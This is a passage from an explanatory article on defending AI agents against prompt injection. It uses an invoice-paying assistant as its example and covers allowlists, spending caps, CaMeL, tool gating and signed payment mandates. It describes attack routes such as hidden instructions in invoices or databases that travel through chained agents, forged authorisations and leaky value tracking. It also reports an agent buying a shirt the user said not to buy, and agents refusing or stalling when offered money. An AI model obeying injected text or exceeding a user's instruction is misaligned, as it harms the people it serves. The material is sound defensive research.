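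Bengio and his colleagues answer part of Branwen's objection by suggesting that a Scientist AI could speed up research and act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate was too high. An organisation could then let agents act in most cases without trusting them fully. Nobody has shown that the proposed system can match the usefulness of agents or estimate harm accurately enough to stop a well-disguised fraud.

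### What governments advise

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies say organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and tests mature.

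One hypothetical example in the guidance resembles the invoice adviser. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and nobody notices for some time because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

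The example illustrates a danger but gives no evidence of how often it occurs, so it cannot supply the risk figure missing from the break-even calculation. The agencies deal with that uncertainty by telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it. Under that assumption, saving $1.33 an invoice would hardly justify letting an agent make payments the company cannot reverse.

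The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary. If a supplier agreed to send invoices monthly instead of weekly, the clerk would have about three-quarters fewer of its invoices to pay, which would save time without AI.

American officials disagree about whether organisations can keep people involved. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news outlet, reports a discussion in Washington on 21 October. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He would let AI tools do the work and report back to employees, but would restrict the tools' privileges and monitor them continuously.

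Their positions may be closer than they sound, because "in the loop" can mean approving every action or supervising the work as a whole. Approving every action takes far more staff time. An agency that made a million payments a year and spent two minutes approving each would need about 33,000 hours, or roughly 18 full-time employees. Rojas's approach would save most of those hours, but the agency would depend on the restrictions and monitoring to stop the errors those employees would have caught.

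## Can the tools be allowed in part?

A company that loses too much time without these tools can restore some of them with limits. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, treats such limits as a trade-off in which the agent can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks but an injection can do less harm.

| Design | What the invoice adviser gets back | What stays exposed |
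|---|---|---|
| Approved-site list | Looking up a supplier on the company register | Injections on permitted pages; data in requests to permitted sites |
| Drafts that a person sends | Most of the work of writing to suppliers | Anything the clerk sends without reading |
| Payments with a hard cap | Paying small bills without a clerk | Every payment up to the cap |
| Signed payment authorisation | Paying bills that fit rules a person approved beforehand | False invoices that fit the rules |
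| Separate models for planning and reading | Sending and paying in steps fixed before anything reads outside text | False facts in the outside text |
| Tools that appear only once authorised | Any tool, at the step that needs it | Misuse of the tool after it appears |

### Site lists, drafts and spending caps

An approved-site list lets the adviser open pages on named sites and blocks the rest. The lists that failed at Google, Microsoft and Salesforce each included a site through which an outsider could collect data, so a shorter list is safer. The invoice adviser may need only the company register and the tax authority's site.

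The builder could go further and replace the browser with a lookup tool that accepts a supplier's registration number and builds the web address itself. The model then cannot write contract prices into the address. It could still encode about 27 bits (log₂ 10⁸) in an invented eight-digit number, but only the register's operator would see them. The lookup result would also be current, unlike the stored pages in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The result could still contain an injection, because a fraudster can choose a company's registered name.

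The drafts on the clerk's screen already save most of the work of writing. Putting them in the mail program, with the address and attachments added, would also spare the clerk the copying, but would make it easier to send one unread. Ordinary software, rather than the AI, should take the address from the supplier records, so that it cannot come from a malicious invoice.

A person can finish a payment in the same way. *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, by Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, describes a humorous experiment in which 11 agents were each offered a prepaid card holding $5 of real money to spend as they liked. Seven refused, one stalled and three gave the money to charity. One ChatGPT agent filled in the donation form and asked whether it should press the button. Another agent chose a charity but left the researchers to complete the $5 donation, which took 15 minutes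 and about $10 of staff time.

The card had a hard cap, so Cesarano and colleagues could lose at most $5 whatever the agents did, even though they had put the card number in the prompt. The cap was set on the card and did not depend on the agents' software.

Capping the payment tool at $500 a bill would raise the break-even risk from 1 in 150,000 to about 1 in 375, because the tool saved about $1.33 an invoice (1.33 ÷ 500). The company would need about 1,125 small invoices without a wrongful payment to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below that level, compared with 450,000 without the cap.

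The bank has to cap the day's total as well as each payment, because an attacker could otherwise send twenty false invoices for $499 each. It could also restrict the tool to accounts already in the supplier records, which would stop most outsiders from collecting anything.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Site lists and spending caps limit where data and money can go. A builder can also limit what outside text can influence by using separate models to read it and to act.

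Willison proposed the "Dual LLM" pattern in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, as in "display summary 1 to the user", without receiving their contents.

This stops a letter from adding steps to the plan, but the letter can still corrupt the data the plan uses. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

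The same researchers designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. With CaMeL, the invoice adviser would handle a query to a supplier as follows.

1. The clerk asks the adviser to query the price on invoice 4471. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the invoice, extract the price and the supplier's email address, compose a message, send it.
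2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the invoice.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the price and the address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Values derived from other values carry their history with them, so the system knows that the address came from an outsider's document. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, the word Hardy used for his tokens.
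5. Before the email goes out, a security rule checks the tags. If the address is one the company already trusts, the interpreter sends the message. If not, it can ask the clerk to approve it.

An instruction hidden in the invoice to email the price list elsewhere has no effect on the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the invoice. The design can also keep the contracts private. The quarantined model has an easier job and so can be smaller, which means a company could run it on its own machines without showing the contracts to the outside provider of the privileged model.

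### How much CaMeL completes and what it stops

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported 67% task completion on AgentDojo, the figure Tallam and Miller (2025) cite in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. A June 2025 revision of the CaMeL paper raised it to 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

Other researchers have since run CaMeL and found that it completed far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted copy on all of AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its security rules on and off.

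| Rerun | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 29.9% (29 of 97) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, rules off | 66.7% (32 of 48) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, rules on | 37.5% (18 of 48) | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, rules off | 70.8% (34 of 48) | 4 of 382 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, rules on | 37.5% (18 of 48) | 0 of 357 |

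Both papers propose a rival defence, so there was no reason to tune CaMeL for the best result. A sample of 16 tasks also has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. But *Kairos* (2026), which proposes another defence, also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. The security result is consistent across the reruns, but the reduction in completed tasks depends heavily on the set-up.

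Completion is low partly because the privileged model has to write the whole program without seeing the documents. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL often ran a valid program that printed the contents of a bill or a list of emails but never gave the answer or took the action the user had asked for.

The security rules account for more of the loss. Garby and colleagues report that a similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its rules and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observe that many of these tasks need data to move in ways no safe rule would permit. Better programming will not recover such tasks, because the user's request is unsafe if the document is false.

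CaMeL can refuse to act on an invoice or ask the clerk about it, but it cannot tell whether the invoice is genuine. Garby and colleagues explain the two successful attacks recorded in CaMeL's own test. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring counted the quotation as a success for the attacker. In the other, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had changed the file. CaMeL's designers say the system is not meant to prevent this second kind of attack. Paying an invoice carries the same risk, because the amount and the payment details come from an outsider's document.

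Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planning model mark a particular file as trusted in advance. Using GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks with its rules on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the task where the agent makes a payment specified in a file. When the researchers removed the option to trust a file, that attack failed too, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

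### Where the separation leaks

About two-thirds of AgentDojo's banking attacks need a tool that the user's task would never call, according to Garby and colleagues. Planning the tool calls before reading any tool results generally defeats these attacks without any rules. Stopping the rest depends on tracking where each value came from, and that tracking can go wrong.

Suppose a program sets a flag to "high" and changes it to "low" only if a private bank balance is below some level. When the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL leaves the flag marked as public, although it reveals that the balance is not below that level. Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Tallam and Miller point to cruder signals, such as a program that requests a web page once for each unit of a secret number, which reveals the number to anyone who counts the requests.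 The privileged model writes the program before any outsider can influence it, so an attacker would normally have to rely on the model producing such a pattern by chance.

Connecting several agents gives an attacker an easier route. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the results and a third sent the summary to a colleague over Slack. Each agent used CaMeL, with no extra security rules. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as coming from its user. The third agent added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

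Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced task completion, but only slightly with the strongest models. If the invoice adviser passes its findings to a separate mail agent, the builder needs this second precaution.

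The separation causes the most difficulty when an agent works through a screen, as it would on a bank's website. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for every screen the agent might meet. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the separation. An attacker could still choose which of the planned branches the agent followed. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site, because the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices. A builder who wants CaMeL to handle payments should therefore connect it to the bank through a tool with named inputs, such as payee and amount.

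### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

CaMeL keeps the tools available and controls the data that goes into them, while conditional exposure controls when the model can see a tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes one version, Risk-Aware Causal Gating. It applies fixed rules to recalculate the list of visible tools at every step, whereas AgentDojo's tool filter lets the model choose its tools at the start of a task.

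The builder first describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it establishes, its risk level and the authorisations it requires. Reading and searching are low risk, reversible changes such as moving a file are medium risk, and sending, deleting, sharing and paying are high risk. An authorisation is also a fact, such as "recipient confirmed". Only a trusted step can establish it, for example a confirmation by the user or a check by the system, and text from a retrieved document never counts as one.

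At each step the software searches for the best path of tools from the facts established so far to the user's goal, and takes the tools that could run next on that path. It then applies the gate:

*V* = { *t* ∈ *F* : *ρ*(*t*) = low, or *α*(*t*) ⊆ *s* }

*V* is the set of tools shown to the model, and *F* is the set of tools that could run next. Each tool *t* has a risk level *ρ*(*t*) and a set of required authorisations *α*(*t*). The set *s* contains the facts established so far. The software shows the model a tool in *F* if it is low risk or if all its authorisations are already in place. If no tool qualifies, the software offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing authorisation. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tool and requests help.

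Suppose the clerk asks the adviser to send the supplier a query about invoice 4471. The email tool is high risk and requires "recipient confirmed".

| Facts established so far | Tool the model sees | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Read invoice | Low risk and next on the path |
| + Invoice contents | Draft query | Low risk and next on the path |
| + Draft | Confirm recipient | Sending is next, but its authorisation is missing |
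| + Recipient confirmed | Send email | Its authorisation is in place |
| + Query sent | None | The goal is complete |

Ordinary software takes an address from the supplier records, and the clerk checks it to confirm the recipient. The payment tool never becomes available, because paying is not a step in sending a query. Any hidden instruction in the invoice enters the conversation at the first step, when the model has no tool for sending or paying.

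The software chooses the path with the lowest score, which is the number of tools plus λ (lambda) times a risk penalty. The builder sets λ. Each high-risk tool adds 4 to the penalty, each medium-risk tool adds 1, and low-risk tools add nothing. A safe path, with only low-risk tools, beats a path with one high-risk tool when λ is greater than the number of extra tools divided by 4. If the safe path is five tools longer, λ has to exceed 1.25.

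### What the gating test measured

Iyer and Babu tested gating on RiskGate, a benchmark they wrote with about 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. It has 102 ordinary tasks and 80 in which a risky tool looks useful before the agent has authority to use it. The agent eventually needs the tool in only some of those 80 tasks. They combined each of the 80 with three wordings of an injected instruction, making 240 attacks.

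They used three main measures:

- *visible risky tools*, the average number of medium- and high-risk tools the agent can see at each step;
- *unauthorised exposure*, the number of times during a task that a risky tool is visible before its authorisations are in place;
- *over-blocking*, the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the software never showed a tool the agent legitimately needed.

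The agent in the main test was a simple program that obeyed an injected instruction whenever it was shown the tool needed to carry it out. Iyer and Babu compared gating with four other ways of choosing which tools to show the agent. One showed every tool, one showed the ten that best matched the words of the request, and one showed the tools whose inputs were all available. The fourth, causal filtering, showed the next tool on the shortest path to the goal and ignored risk.

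| Method | Visible risky tools | Unauthorised exposures per task | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Best match to the request | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Inputs available | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Causal filtering | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% | 89% | 50% |
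| Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from showing only the next tool needed. Causal filtering exposed almost as few risky tools as gating did, but it failed on tasks where a risky tool offered a shortcut. With λ at 0.5, the penalty was too small to stop the software from choosing the shortcut. The gate then withheld the tool, and half the tasks that needed authorisation failed. A badly set λ therefore reduced the number of completed tasks but let no injection through.

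Iyer and Babu then replaced the simple program with seven hosted language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Every model made the injected call in 25% of attacks under causal filtering and in none under gating. Every model also completed all the tasks that needed authorisation. Gating used about 17% more tokens per task because it sometimes added a confirmation step.

The identical 25% is less impressive than it looks because the models may have had little chance to refuse the injected call. The figure equals the share of tasks that offered a shortcut (20 of 80), so each model must have made the call essentially every time the tool was visible, whereas Claude models resist most injections in other tests. Iyer and Babu's software forced the models to choose a tool where it could, and causal filtering often leaves only one on the list.

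The zero follows from the tool's absence, so the attacks confirm that the gate ran correctly but are weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere. Iyer and Babu wrote the tools, risk labels, tasks and attacks themselves, and they call the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo the most important gap. Each RiskGate task also came with its goal and starting facts already in the required form, whereas a clerk who types "deal with this morning's invoices" supplies neither.

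The guarantee fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation. When injected text could add "recipient confirmed" to the list of facts, the attacks' success rate under gating rose from zero to 25%, the same as under causal filtering. A builder could make this mistake without noticing. In RiskGate, reading an email is one of the steps that can confirm a recipient, based on verified details of the message. Those details can show which address sent the email, but not whether the address belongs to the real supplier. RiskGate also lists reading a file as the step that establishes approval to delete it. A company would want a person or an independent record to confirm both the recipient and the approval to delete.

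Gating also does not prevent the model from misusing a tool once it has access. At the fourth step of the invoice query, the model has the email tool and may still have the hidden instruction in its conversation. It could add contract prices to the message or change the address, because the gate checked only that someone had confirmed a recipient, not that the email goes to that recipient. Ordinary software can prevent this by sending exactly the text the clerk saw to the address the clerk confirmed. CaMeL's tags would also help, because they apply to what goes into the tool call.

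### Who should check a payment mandate?

A signed payment mandate is one way to make an authorisation hard to forge. It is a record of what a person has allowed an agent to buy or pay, with a digital signature that shows who issued it and whether anybody has altered it.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The shop receives a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Each company's records can be accurate without showing whether the user authorised this purchase.

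Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn the user's request into a rule that other systems can enforce, get the user's approval, and sign the rule. A reference number would link the rule to every later request for the same task. A shop would check the rule before completing a sale, and refuse if the rule did not allow buying. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already creates records of the limits a user approved but, according to Luitel, does not specify who bears the loss in a dispute or how long each company has to keep its records.

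The agent's own software can check a mandate sooner and with less effort than anyone else. But that software may be what failed, as it was in the shirt example, and an attacker who has taken it over could skip the check. A check by the shop does not depend on the agent's provider, but the shop earns money from the sale, and every shop has to build the check correctly.

For invoices, a check by the seller gives no protection when the seller is the fraudster. Luitel's principle is that somebody should check the rule where the money moves, which for the invoice adviser suggests the company's bank. A mandate could allow one payment of up to $5,000 to a named account for invoice 4471 before the end of the month. The bank would refuse any other payment the adviser's software requested.

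If the model drafts the mandate after reading a poisoned invoice, the clerk may sign a mandate that contains the attacker's account number. Software could instead fill in the account from the supplier records and the amount from the purchase order, both of which existed before the invoice arrived. Luitel's article makes an argument but reports no test, so nobody yet knows how much fraud such checks would prevent.

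### Approval fatigue

Drafts, CaMeL, gating and mandates all rely at some point on a person's approval. People who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's acknowledgement that the system brings "a user burden", and worries about any design that needs ordinary users to think about security rules. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged.

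Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, suggest asking the user for approval less often by sorting actions into three tiers. Read-only actions on open data would go ahead after a basic check of where the data came from. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. Emails, bank transfers and other irreversible or externally visible actions would need full checks and approval with more than one form of identification. Tallam and Miller expect CaMeL to complete more tasks this way but report no test of the tiers.

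The number of approval requests depends heavily on which actions need approval. If the adviser makes five tool calls for each of 300 invoices a month, asking the clerk about every call would mean 1,500 requests. Asking only about new email addresses and changed bank accounts might mean ten, which would leave the clerk time to phone the supplier about each one. The risk then moves to the actions that go ahead without approval. For example, a dishonest supplier whose account has not changed could overcharge by a small amount without triggering a request.

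Waiting for approval also interrupts the agent. *Kairos* describes a defence that can hold back an agent's actions while the rest of the task continues. Tasks that continued after one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued after two or more kept only 62%. A builder can limit this loss by putting the approval step after the adviser's analysis, when all that remains is to send or pay.

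The content of an approval request matters as much as how often the clerk sees one. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should generate the approval screen from the actual tool call and show the recipient, the amount and the full text of any message, because a hijacked model could describe a false payment as routine. The company can test whether the clerk still reads the requests by planting a few false ones each month and counting how many the clerk approves. If the clerk approves most of them, the company should judge the risk as if the adviser were sending messages and making payments without approval.
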